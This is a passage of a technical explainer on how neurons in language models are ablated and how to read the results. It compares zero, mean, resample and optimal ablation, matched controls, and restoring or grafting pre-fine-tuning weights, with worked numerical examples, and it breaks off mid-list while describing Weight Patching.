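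A fairer comparison replaces each selected neuron with a random one from the same layer that has a similar average activation. Matching the size of each neuron's contribution (its activation multiplied by the length of its output vector d) is better still, since a neuron with a large activation can contribute little if d is short. Shilov and colleagues used shuffled groups as a baseline, which were harder to beat than ordinary random groups because they consisted of neurons that had already scored highly.

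The units in AlKhamissi and colleagues' study are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer. Each layer adds to the stream, so a coordinate that responds strongly to sentences after one layer is likely to do so after the next. The selected units may therefore include the same coordinate at many layers, and removing it repeatedly would erase that part of the stream almost completely. Their random groups, drawn from all the remaining units, would rarely include the same coordinate at so many layers. A matched control group would use random coordinates but repeat them across the same layers.

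The number of random groups also matters. With three random groups, a selected group of no special importance will still be the most damaging of the four one time in four, so the comparison is weak evidence for any one model. The probability falls to 1 in 20 with 19 random groups and 1 in 100 with 99. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew only three per model, but they found the same pattern in all ten models, so chance is unlikely to explain their overall result.

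Comparing the selected group with random groups, even perfectly matched ones, can't show that the whole group matters. Suppose a single neuron in the selected group causes all the damage. A random 1% of the model's neurons has only a 1% chance of containing that neuron, so nearly every random group will look harmless, and the selected group will look special even though only one of its neurons matters.

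### Testing for damage to other tasks

To show that a group of neurons supports a particular ability, researchers need to test the ablated model on other tasks too. A model that can no longer write coherent text will fail a medical exam even if the ablation left its medical knowledge intact.

Tanwar and colleagues report only medical tests for their ablation. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores 25%. If it scored 75% before ablation, falling to guessing would be a relative drop of two-thirds, close to the 62.6% average drop after the team removed the top 5% of neurons. When they removed every neuron in the ranking, scores fell by 93%, which suggests that the models often failed to give a usable answer. The results are therefore compatible with either a loss of medical knowledge or a general breakdown.

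The neurons that Qin and colleagues found have a general effect. In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, removing them reduced scores on all seven benchmarks to exactly zero, including one with multiple-choice science questions. Qin and colleagues conclude that the neurons support basic language processing rather than particular tasks.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* chose its 28 selective neurons by comparing HellaSwag questions with random inputs, and describes them as "task-sensitive". If they are, removing them should lower the HellaSwag score more than the scores on the other five benchmarks. The last column of the table, calculated from the reported scores, shows how much of the model's advantage over guessing disappeared on each benchmark.

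| Benchmark | Guessing | Intact | 28 neurons removed | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 66.9 | 52.9 | 33% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 55.7 | 40.9 | 48% |
| XWinograd | 50 | 86.5 | 68.6 | 49% |
| XStoryCloze | 50 | 72.4 | 60.5 | 53% |
| MMLU | 25 | 45.9 | 32.0 | 67% |
| TriviaQA | 0 | 36.3 | 2.0 | 94% |

Performance fell least on HellaSwag. The neurons matter a great deal, but this isn't evidence that they are specific to the task used to find them. They may respond to something that all six benchmarks share and random web text lacks, such as a question-and-answer format.

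Language is an especially hard case because, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, a model without its language units can't understand its input and so can't do any task presented in words. In people, damage to the brain's language areas can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact, but we can't test for the same separation in a model that receives every problem as text.

For other abilities, the team used comparisons within a single task. They looked for units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic, removed the top 1% and gave the models mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. If the units support demanding reasoning, performance should fall more on harder questions, but this happened clearly in only three of ten models. For units involved in reasoning about other people's beliefs, the team found evidence of specialisation in four of ten. Because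 the questions within each test have the same format and similar content, general damage to language is less likely to explain a difference in performance between them.

Some tasks are more fragile than others. TriviaQA requires the model to produce an exact answer, and the model's score fell almost to zero when either the 28 selective neurons or the larger group of 560 was removed. Someone who had tested only TriviaQA and HellaSwag might have concluded that both groups specialise in trivia. Neuroscientists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one area harms task A more than task B, and damage to another harms B more than A. To run the equivalent test on a language model, researchers can choose one group of neurons for each task, remove each group separately and test the model on both tasks each time. If removing either group harms the same task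 more, that task is probably just easier to disrupt.

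## What value to put in place of a removed neuron

The result of ablating a neuron depends on the value that replaces its activation. The same group of neurons can look essential with one value and irrelevant with another.

The table lists the four main options. In it, a(P) is the neuron's activation on the prompt P, and P′ is another prompt drawn at random from a reference collection.

| Method | Replacement for a(P) | What it deletes | What it keeps or adds |
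|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | the neuron's whole contribution | nothing |
| Mean ablation | the average of a(P′) over the collection | differences between prompts | the neuron's average output |
| Resample ablation | a(P′) for one P′ | the link between the activation and P | whatever P and P′ have in common, plus information about P′ |
| Optimal ablation | the constant c that minimises the average KL divergence from the intact model | differences between prompts | the constant output that does least damage |

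*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that zeroing a component is equivalent to deleting it, while mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a bias, a fixed vector that the model adds on every prompt. The paper studies attention heads and MLP blocks, but the same applies to a neuron. Mean ablation replaces the neuron's output a × d with ā × d, where a is its activation, ā is its average activation, and d is its output weight vector.

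Mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the reference collection, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Their effect therefore depends on the choice of collection. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 after the word "an" and 0 after any other word. If every reference prompt ends in "an", the average is 3 and mean ablation changes nothing. If the collection is ordinary text, the average is close to 0 and mean ablation removes nearly all of the neuron's contribution after "an".

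Miller and colleagues show the same effect in a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. The model uses one of its connections only for the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing that connection destroys the position information, but resampling its value from another input preserves it. Three automatic search methods made mistakes when judged by which connections matter under zero ablation, but all three were perfect when judged by which connections matter under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't by itself define which components a task needs, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task.

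### A neuron that is always near 2.5

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6 on three prompts, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the logit margin. The table shows how much the margin drops under three ablation methods. For resampling, each prompt uses the activation from the next prompt, and the third uses the activation from the first.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
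| Activation | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Drop after zero ablation | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Drop after mean ablation | −0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Drop after resample ablation | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |

The neuron seems to supply a full point of margin under zero ablation but to have almost no effect under mean ablation. Both results are correct, because the model relies on the neuron's output even though that output carries almost no information about which prompt the model is processing.

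The size of the change on each prompt matters because positive and negative changes can cancel in an average. If the activations were 0, 2.5 and 5, the drops in margin after mean ablation would be −1, 0 and 1, and the average drop would be zero.

### Deleting information and inserting false information

Replacing a neuron's activation can do damage in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. In deletion, later layers lose information about the prompt that they would have used. In spoofing, the replacement value gives later layers misleading information. The model may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or the value may conflict with the other activations and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

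Their example classifier has two possible inputs and two labels, and relies on a single component to tell the inputs apart. If the model lost that information and responded sensibly, it would give each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from the intact model would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If someone instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and this spoofing alone raises the KL divergence from ln 2 to infinity.

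Replacing a component's value with zero can also distort a model's output. If the value is −1 for one input and 1 for the other, zero is halfway between them and may well split the output evenly between the two corresponding answers. If the values are 2 and 3, zero might have the effect of an extreme version of 2, or produce a response that the model never gives normally.

Yavuz patched the two-step *Lion King* question with activations from a question whose answer is "Simba", which is close to deliberate spoofing. Across his three models, patching raised the intermediate answer's logit by a median of 4.1 and zeroing raised it by a median of 2.7, although zeroing lowered the correct answer's logit more. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing raised the intermediate answer's logit by only 0.5. He chose separate neurons for the two interventions, so the replacement values may not explain the whole difference.

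### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson want to measure the best performance a model could have achieved without a component. They start with replacements that carry no information about the current prompt, which include zero, the mean and a value from an unrelated random prompt. If two such replacements do different amounts of damage, the extra damage can't come from losing information about the prompt, because both remove all of it. They therefore use the constant that does the least damage:

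c* = the value of c that minimises the average of KL(intact model on P, model on P with a set to c)

If a neuron's replacement value can't depend on the prompt, no choice does less damage on average than the best constant. The average damage from a random value is an average of the damage from the constants it could take, and the best constant can't be worse than that average. In practice, Li and Janson start from the neuron's mean activation and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

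The mean is the best constant to replace a neuron's activation with when the rest of the model is linear and the loss is squared error. Transformers are not linear, so the mean can be a poor choice. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0 on 60% of prompts and 5 on the other 40%, replacing it with the mean sets it to 2, a value it never normally takes.

Li and Janson compared the methods on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using prompts in which the model chooses between two names. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces each activation with the one from the same prompt with different names. The replacement still carries information about the rest of the sentence, so this method deletes less than the others.

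| Method | Average KL divergence caused | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, optimal ablation did a third as much damage as mean ablation and a ninth as much as zero ablation. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing causes most of the damage in the usual measurements. Optimal and counterfactual ablation gave similar results for the median component, but counterfactual ablation did about eight times as much damage on average, so their results must have differed greatly for some components.

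They also used optimal ablation to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They hid the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", and restored the original outputs of a few layers at a time to measure how much of the answer's lost probability returned. When they hid the subject with an optimal constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. When they used random noise instead, restoring five attention layers there recovered at most 20.2%. Groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The optimal constant therefore separated important layers from unimportant ones more clearly than noise did.

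Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may leave some spoofing, because a component that normally carries precise information may have no neutral value. The best constant could also activate a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. However, the backup heads in GPT-2 small show that unused or barely used mechanisms exist.

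Group ablation can also require a lot of computation, because the best constants depend on which other components are missing. A researcher would have to search for them again for each group, so testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons would take 4,096 searches. With thousands of neurons in one layer, the constants can also combine to add almost any fixed vector to the residual stream. A researcher who fits them on a few prompts should measure the damage on new ones, because the vector may suit only the original prompts.

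### Why almost any ablation is off-distribution

Setting each removed neuron to an ordinary value can still produce an unusual combination of values. Suppose neuron B's activation is always twice neuron A's, and on one prompt A is 1 and B is 2. If a researcher sets B to its average of 3, both values are common, but A = 1 and B = 3 never occur together in the unmodified model.

Li and Janson argue that nearly every ablation of an internal component produces off-distribution activations. The other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's activation almost exactly, so changing one without the others produces a combination that would almost never occur in normal operation. If so, researchers can't avoid the problem by choosing a better constant, and it is more useful to check whether the new combination distorts the computation in later layers.

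An unusual combination of activations does no harm if later layers respond to it as they would to the original, while an ordinary one can be misleading if it belongs to another prompt. A model trained with dropout could learn to treat zero as a sign that a neuron is missing. Li and Janson point out that such training would make zero ablation more accurate but also encourage redundancy.

### A group that passes every test except one

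Yavuz found that zeroing a group of neurons can have a large effect even when the group carries no detectable information about the question. He gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, he used gradient estimates and the effects of zeroing individual neurons to choose 12 neurons from layers 14 and 21, and then zeroed each of their 4,096 subsets separately.

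The results looked like strong evidence that the neurons help to answer the questions:

- **Size of the effect.** Zeroing all 12 lowered the logit margin between the right and wrong letters by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.
- **Additivity.** The sum of single-neuron effects explained 99% of the variation between subsets, with a slope of 1.00, and no pair showed a clear interaction.
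- **Transfer to new wordings.** When Yavuz reworded a question, the ranking of the subsets stayed almost the same, with correlations between 0.96 and 1.00.
- **Transfer to new questions.** On ten questions that he had not used to choose the neurons, a group from the first ten lowered the margin by 24%, compared with about 1% in the opposite direction for random neurons.

Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with values from other capital questions instead of zeros. Values from questions with the same correct letter had no measurable effect on the margin, and values from questions with the other correct letter raised it by about 1%. Using the average over other questions also had no effect.

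This happened because the activations had a median size of 2.53 but typically differed by only 0.12 from the neuron's average on the other questions. Zeroing them removed a large, nearly constant output, while copying values from another question replaced each activation with almost the same number.

One neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect on all ten questions, and still did when Yavuz swapped the two options, so its constant output can't simply favour the letter A or the letter B. It may affect how strongly later components respond to information about the question, but the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism.

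The model depends on these neurons, since its margin falls by about a quarter without them. But Yavuz found no evidence that they help it distinguish Paris from Stockholm. He tested only one small model on 20 questions in a single format, so the neurons might vary more on other text.

### Why random neurons can't reveal this problem

A random-neuron control applies the same replacement value to randomly chosen neurons. It can show that zeroing the selected neurons does more damage than zeroing random ones, but not whether the damage comes from losing information about the question or just from losing a large constant output. Testing more random groups would make the difference more certain but wouldn't explain it.

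A content-matched control keeps the same neurons and changes the replacement. The new values come from prompts that share the format of the original but differ in the content under study. If the neurons carry that content and the model relies on them for it, the answer should change. Using both replacements helps to separate several possibilities:

| Effect of zeroing | Effect of values from matched prompts | Likely explanation |
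|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Differences in the neurons' output between these prompts affect the answer |
| Large | Small | The model needs an output that is nearly the same on all these prompts |
| Small | Large | The neurons were almost inactive here, and the new values mislead later layers |
| Small | Small | The neurons contribute little, or other components compensate |

The case in the third row can occur when a neuron is active only on French text. Zeroing it on an English prompt changes nothing, but inserting its value from a French prompt could make the model more likely to continue in French.

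The last row shows why a content-matched control can't rule out redundancy. If neurons outside the group carry the same information, the answer may stay the same even though the group carries that information too. Yavuz's null result is stronger because he also showed that the activations hardly varied.

The control also depends on what the matched prompts have in common. If Yavuz had taken values only from questions with the same correct letter, he could have missed neurons that carry the letter. He tested both kinds of prompts and found no sign that these neurons carried either the letter or the city.

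His two-step questions gave a different result. He chose another set of neurons in Qwen3-1.7B by zeroing them, and zeroing each group typically lowered the margin by 131% of its original size. Replacing the neurons' values with those from a different question lowered it by 137%, so their specific values clearly mattered. But part of that drop could be spoofing, since the new values came from a question with a different answer.

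### Why the problem can grow with the size of the group

For a group of neurons in one layer, we can split the output into a constant part and a part that varies between prompts. Write a_j for the activation of neuron j, ā_j for its average and d_j for its output vector:

group output = Σ ā_j × d_j + Σ (a_j − ā_j) × d_j

Mean ablation removes only the variation in each neuron's contribution around its average, while zero ablation removes the average contribution too. In a large group, the average contributions can add up to a very large total, even if each one is small.

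Suppose 1,000 neurons each have an average output of length 0.1. If their directions are unrelated, the outputs mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about 0.1 × √1,000, or 3.2. If each neuron instead contributes 0.05 along one shared direction, those components add up to 50. Zeroing the group then moves the residual stream by about 50 in the same direction on every prompt.

A shift this large can also change the length of the residual stream vector, which affects the normalization before every later attention and MLP block. If normalization divides by 40 instead of 50, every remaining contribution grows by a quarter, which can push the inputs of those blocks outside their usual range. Mean ablation usually changes the length less because it keeps the neuron's average output.

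Li and Janson's experiments partly support the idea that spoofing grows with the amount removed. They searched GPT-2 small for the best circuits of 1,000 connections and ablated all the other connections. Optimal ablation did 88% less damage than resample ablation, 62% less than mean ablation and 32% less than counterfactual ablation. These advantages were larger for smaller circuits, where more of the model was ablated.

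Optimal ablation had a larger advantage in circuits than for single components over resample and counterfactual ablation, but not over mean ablation. Optimal ablation did 38% as much damage as mean ablation in the circuits of 1,000 connections and 33% as much for the median single component. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because in the circuit experiment Li and Janson ablated connections instead of whole components and searched for a separate circuit for each method.

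### Resampling neurons together or separately

A researcher can resample a group of neurons jointly, taking every neuron's value from the same prompt P′, or separately, drawing a different prompt for each neuron. Both methods give each neuron values from its normal range, but separate resampling breaks the relationships between neurons in the group.

Suppose 100 neurons in one layer write to the same direction, and each activation has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how much their total output along that direction varies under the two methods.

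| Relationship between the neurons | Joint resampling | Separate resampling |
|---|---|---|
| All activations rise and fall together, and all outputs point the same way | 100 | 10 |
| The neurons form 50 pairs with equal activations and opposite outputs | 0 | 10 |

In the second case, each pair always cancels in the intact model. Joint resampling preserves the cancellation, while separate resampling produces an output that never normally occurs. A researcher might conclude that the group is important even though the damage comes only from breaking up the pairs.

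In the first case, separate resampling makes the group look less important. The neurons normally send a strong signal because they all change together. When their values come from different prompts, most of the differences cancel and the result resembles mean ablation.

Joint resampling is usually the better test of what a group contributes as a unit, because the group's combined output within a layer is one that the model produces on a real prompt. That output can still conflict with neurons outside the group or make the model respond to P as if it were P′. Repeating the test with many choices of P′ shows whether the result depends on one unusual prompt. If joint and separate resampling give very different results, the relationships between the neurons matter.

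### How much the methods disagree in practice

In the image classifiers of Morcos and colleagues, mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation, even though the average would seem to keep more of the normal output. This may be because the networks used ReLU, which turns every negative input into zero. Zero may therefore have been a common activation for many units, while the average may have been rare.

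In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced activations with their most common value, which they call peak ablation. They studied coordinates inside attention heads, not MLP neurons, and removed random sets of increasing size. For resampling, they used activations from running the model on random characters, random tokens or text written by another model.

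The table shows how often Mistral 7B predicted the right next token and how often RoBERTa filled in the right missing token. With no neurons removed, Mistral 7B was right about 60% of the time and RoBERTa about 73%.

| Replacement | Mistral, 50% removed | Mistral, 90% removed | RoBERTa, 50% removed | RoBERTa, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 51.3 | 11.7 | 52.6 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 10.8 | 51.1 | 10.5 |
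| Zero | 48.0 | 9.5 | 48.7 | 11.2 |
| Values from random characters | 27.0 | 1.0 | 18.6 | 3.2 |
| Values from random tokens | 26.1 | 7.4 | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| Values from generated text | 17.9 | 4.1 | 16.1 | 2.3 |

The three constants gave similar results when half the neurons were removed, probably because most of these activations were centred near zero. In RoBERTa, their order reversed when 90% were removed. Resampling did much more damage in most cases, but resampling from matched prompts might not, because values from random characters or unrelated text may conflict with almost everything else in the prompt. The results may also differ for MLP neurons, whose activations have a different distribution.

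For a fine-tuned model, restoring a neuron's weights from before fine-tuning provides a less arbitrary reference point than any of these constants.

Scores for a whole circuit can depend heavily on the replacement. Miller and colleagues re-examined a circuit for choosing between two names in GPT-2 small. The original study had kept the circuit, replaced everything else with mean activations and recovered 87% of the logit margin. The circuit consistently scored lower when Miller and colleagues used resampling instead. Its score also rose with the number of prompts they used to calculate the mean. They could get scores above 100% or below 0% by also changing other details, such as which token positions they ablated. The original researchers might have found a different circuit if they had chosen a different ablation method at the start.

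More recent results suggest that zero and mean ablation often agree about large groups. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both methods on groups of MLP neurons in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, they scored the neurons and grouped those that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the task's examples. They then ablated each task's group and tested the model on all six tasks.

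Across all pairs of groups and tasks, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.86 for neurons chosen by one gradient-based score and 0.80 for those chosen by another. The main conclusions held with either method, but with a correlation of 0.80, the two methods can still disagree widely about individual groups. The groups looked more specific to their own tasks under mean ablation. With the first score, removing a task's own group lowered accuracy more than removing another task's group did, by 29.4 points under zero ablation and 36.1 points under mean ablation. One possible reason is that zeroing also removes constant outputs that several tasks need.

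Li and Subramani may have found more agreement than Yavuz partly because of how they chose their neurons. Both of their scores multiply a gradient by the difference between a neuron's activation on a prompt and its activation on an altered version with a different answer. A neuron whose activation is always near 2.5 gets a score close to zero, so it is unlikely to be chosen. Yavuz chose his capital-question neurons by the effect of zeroing them, which favours neurons with large constant outputs.

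## Restoring pre-fine-tuning weights as a form of ablation

Zero, mean and resample ablation all require someone to choose a replacement value. For a fine-tuned model, the base model already supplies one: the weights each neuron had before fine-tuning. Restoring a group of neurons takes four steps:

1. Take the fine-tuned model and the exact base model from which its training started. Neuron 500 in layer 10 is then the same neuron in both.
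2. Choose a group of neurons, S.
3. For each neuron in S, copy the gate, up and down vectors from the base model into the fine-tuned model, and leave all other weights as they are.
4. Run this hybrid model on the same prompts and compare its performance with that of the fine-tuned model.

The prompts should match token for token across models. Chat models usually receive special markers around each message and base models don't, so giving each model its usual format would change the input as well as the weights.

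### What fine-tuning changed in a neuron

Suppose a neuron adds 5.0 to the logit margin with its base weights and 5.2 with its fine-tuned weights. Zeroing the neuron lowers the margin by 5.2, its whole contribution, while restoring its base weights lowers the margin by only 0.2, the amount by which fine-tuning changed that contribution. The table compares this neuron with three others, assuming that the rest of the network doesn't respond to the ablation.

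| What fine-tuning did to the neuron | Contribution, base weights | Contribution, fine-tuned weights | Drop after zeroing | Drop after restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left it almost unchanged | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Gave it a new role | 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Silenced it | −4.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Reversed it | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

When fine-tuning improves a model by silencing a neuron, zeroing that neuron has no effect because it already contributes nothing. Restoring its pre-fine-tuning weights makes the model perform worse, which shows that silencing it helped. Restoring a neuron that fine-tuning didn't change has no effect, however much the model depends on it.

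When Tanwar and colleagues zeroed the most active neurons in medical versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, scores on medical tests fell sharply. Those neurons may have been just as important before the medical training. Restoring their base weights would show how much of their importance came from that training.

### Grafting, and how it relates to restoration

Weight grafting is the reverse of restoration. It copies chosen fine-tuned weights into the base model and measures how much performance improves. Let C be the set of all weights that fine-tuning changed, including attention weights, and let P(A) be the base model's performance after grafting the weights in a subset A of C. Then P(∅) is the base model's original performance, and P(C) is the fine-tuned model's.

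Restoring S in the fine-tuned model leaves fine-tuned weights everywhere in C except in S. Grafting everything in C except S into the base model produces exactly the same hybrid. Write C∖S for the weights in C that are not in S. Then:

loss from restoring S = P(C) − P(C∖S)

gain from grafting C∖S = P(C∖S) − P(∅)

When we add these two lines, P(C∖S) cancels:

loss from restoring S + gain from grafting C∖S = P(C) − P(∅)

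For example, if the base model scores 20%, the fine-tuned model 80% and the hybrid 65%, the loss is 15 points and the gain is 45, which add up to the full gap of 60. The sum is exact for any score that depends only on the model and the prompts. The loss and the gain are therefore one measurement reported in two ways, so they can't confirm each other.

### Why restoring and grafting can rank groups differently

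Restoring S and grafting S are separate experiments because restoration removes fine-tuning's changes to S while keeping its other changes, whereas grafting adds the changes to S without the others.

Suppose fine-tuning changed four groups of neurons, A, A′, B and B′. The changes to either A or A′ raise the score by 30 points, and having both adds nothing more. The changes to B and B′ raise it by 20 points, but only together. A base model that scores 20 therefore scores 70 after fine-tuning.

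| Group | Loss from restoring it | Gain from grafting it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 0 |

Restoration ranks B above A, but grafting reverses the order. The interaction between a group and the rest of the fine-tuned changes is the gain from grafting the group minus the loss from restoring it. This is +30 for A, which has a substitute, and −20 for B, which needs a partner. The two methods give the same number only when the interaction is zero.

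Both patterns can occur in the same model. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) studied facts that language models had learned during fine-tuning. Unlike ordinary grafting, their method can switch between base and fine-tuned weights from one token position to the next. The models could attach the new information to a name while processing that name, or recall it at the last token before the answer. Either route was enough for some facts, but the model needed both for others.

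### Early experiments on layers and individual weights

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) applied restoration to whole layers in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* They trained image classifiers and then reset one layer at a time to the random values it had before training. Resetting some layers barely affected accuracy, while resetting others reduced it almost to chance. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not clearly predict how much accuracy would fall. Even where resetting a layer had little effect, replacing its weights with new random values often reduced accuracy much more, so a small effect from resetting doesn't mean that the network can do without the layer.

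Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of weights that would carry a skill into a base model. They mostly used RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, and fine-tuned it on classification tasks. They wrote grafting as a formula:

θ_graft = γ × θ_ft + (1 − γ) × θ_base

The mask γ is 1 for each weight taken from the fine-tuned model and 0 for each weight taken from the base model. To find a good mask, the researchers started with the weights that changed most during fine-tuning. They then adjusted the mask for 100 steps to reduce the model's errors on the task, without training the weights.

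They grafted at most 0.01% of the weights. This is fewer than 8,500 weights, while a single neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 12,288. The grafted models kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy when fine-tuning used 4,096 examples per class. The last column of the table gives a stricter measure, calculated from the reported scores.

| Task | Guessing | Fine-tuned | Grafted | Advantage over guessing kept |
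|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 50 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 100% |
| AG News (topic) | 25 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 98% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 33 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 92% |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 50 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 91% |

Each graft is equivalent to taking the fine-tuned model and restoring the other 99.99% of its weights to their pre-fine-tuning values. Undoing nearly all of fine-tuning in this way lowered the QNLI score by only 3.3 points. But this doesn't show that the selected weights are necessary. Testing that would require restoring only those weights in the fine-tuned model, and other weights might adequately substitute for them.

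Panigrahi and colleagues also tried setting the weights outside the mask to zero instead of restoring their pre-trained values. Without retraining, the model then failed even when the mask kept 90% of the weights. RoBERTa clearly depended on the weights outside the mask, even though it did not need their fine-tuned values.

When the grafts were this small, those made from the weights that had changed most performed much worse than those made from the learned masks, so the size of a change is an unreliable guide to its importance. However, the search for a mask used training examples to choose among about 85 million weights, so it may have added some learning instead of only finding where fine-tuning had put the skill. Still, the grafted models gave the same answers as the fine-tuned ones on about 95% of single-sentence test examples and 89% of sentence pairs, which is some evidence that they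 worked in a similar way.

Whether a small graft exists also depends on how the model was trained. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. When the researchers fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a more common optimizer, they found no small grafts that performed well until they added a penalty on the total size of the weight changes.

The team also fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and learned a separate mask for each. To compare tasks, they measured the share of the improvement that a graft recovered:

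relative gain = (P_graft − P_base) / (P_ft − P_base)

A mask for one task mainly helped that task and similar ones, and the masks for different tasks overlapped little. Combining the masks for several tasks recovered around 70% of the gains on those tasks. These grafts worked even when the model was trained with AdamW and no penalty, perhaps because training on several tasks at once helps keep the tasks separate within the model.

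### A restored neuron still receives fine-tuned inputs

Restoring a neuron's weights does not restore the residual stream input it received in the base model, because earlier layers keep their fine-tuned weights. The table gives an invented neuron's contribution to the logit margin for all four combinations of base or fine-tuned weights with base or fine-tuned input.

| | Inputs from the base model | Inputs from the fine-tuned model |
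|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuned weights | 1.2 | 4.0 |

The neuron's contribution is 1.0 in the base model and 4.0 in the fine-tuned model. Restoring its original weights in the fine-tuned model lowers the contribution only to 3.5, and putting its fine-tuned weights into the base model raises it only to 1.2. Most of the increase came from changes in earlier layers, to which this neuron responds.

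Running both models on the same prompt and copying the neuron's activation from one into the other gives a different result. If the output vector d is the same in both models, inserting the fine-tuned activation into the base model raises the contribution from 1.0 to 4.0. The activation carries the effects of every earlier change, including changes to weights outside the neuron.

Copying a neuron's activation therefore tests whether the neuron is on a route by which fine-tuning affects the output, while grafting its weights tests whether fine-tuning changed something important in the neuron itself. Sun and colleagues compared the two methods on the same base model and prompts. On one task, the highest-scoring components for activations were mostly attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, but those for weights included many more neurons in early layers.

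### Input and output weights change together

Fine-tuning can change when a neuron activates, through g and u, and what it writes, through d. The effects of these changes multiply. If a neuron's activation rises from 2 to 3 during fine-tuning, and the effect of its output vector on the margin rises from 1 to 2 per unit of activation, its contribution to the margin rises from 2 to 6.

| Weights restored | Contribution | Loss |
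|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Gate and up only | 4 | 2 |
| Down only | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 2 | 4 |

The separate losses add up to 5, but restoring all three vectors together causes a loss of only 4. There is no unique way to divide the loss between the input side and the output side, which is a good reason to restore the whole neuron.

Restoring only part of each neuron can help show what kind of change matters. Sun and colleagues ranked neurons by the changes to each vector separately. Rankings by the gate or up vector alone largely agreed with the ranking for the whole neuron, but the ranking by the down vector alone agreed much less. Grafting neurons chosen by the gate and up vectors together recovered the most performance. For the instructions studied, changes to when neurons activate seem to have mattered more than changes to what they add to the residual stream.

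### The hybrid model was never trained

Restoring some of the pre-fine-tuning weights creates a mixture of two models that were each trained as a complete network, but the mixture itself was never trained. Suppose fine-tuning raises one neuron's constant contribution by 3 and lowers another's by 3. The changes cancel, so they don't affect behaviour. Restoring only the first neuron leaves the second one's −3 uncancelled and may do damage, even though neither change was part of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

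A fair control restores random neurons that are in the same layers as the target neurons and whose weights changed by a similar amount during fine-tuning. Matching neurons by average activation, which helps when zeroing them, isn't enough here because a very active neuron may have barely changed, and restoring it would then do almost nothing. Testing unrelated abilities also helps separate the loss of a new skill from general disruption.

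Another check is to restore the weights halfway:

θ_half = 0.5 × θ_ft + 0.5 × θ_base

A halfway model sets every weight in the group midway between its fine-tuned and pre-fine-tuned values. Fully restoring half the neurons would be a different experiment. If performance falls gradually from the fine-tuned model to the fully restored one, a plausible explanation is that restoring the weights simply removes what fine-tuning changed. If the halfway model performs worse than both, the mixture itself is probably causing the problem.

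### Weight Patching

Sun and colleagues used Weight Patching, their form of grafting, to look for the neurons where instruction tuning had stored a behaviour. They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B.

They used six kinds of instruction from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas or entirely in capital letters. Checking a complete answer is a poor way to measure one neuron, because a small internal change may not alter whether the answer passes. They therefore built an internal measure, the anchor score, in four steps:

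1. **Pairs of prompts.** They ran the fine-tuned model on prompts that contained an instruction and on the same prompts without it.
2. **A direction.** At a chosen token position, they averaged the difference that the instruction made to the residual stream. This gave one vector for each layer.
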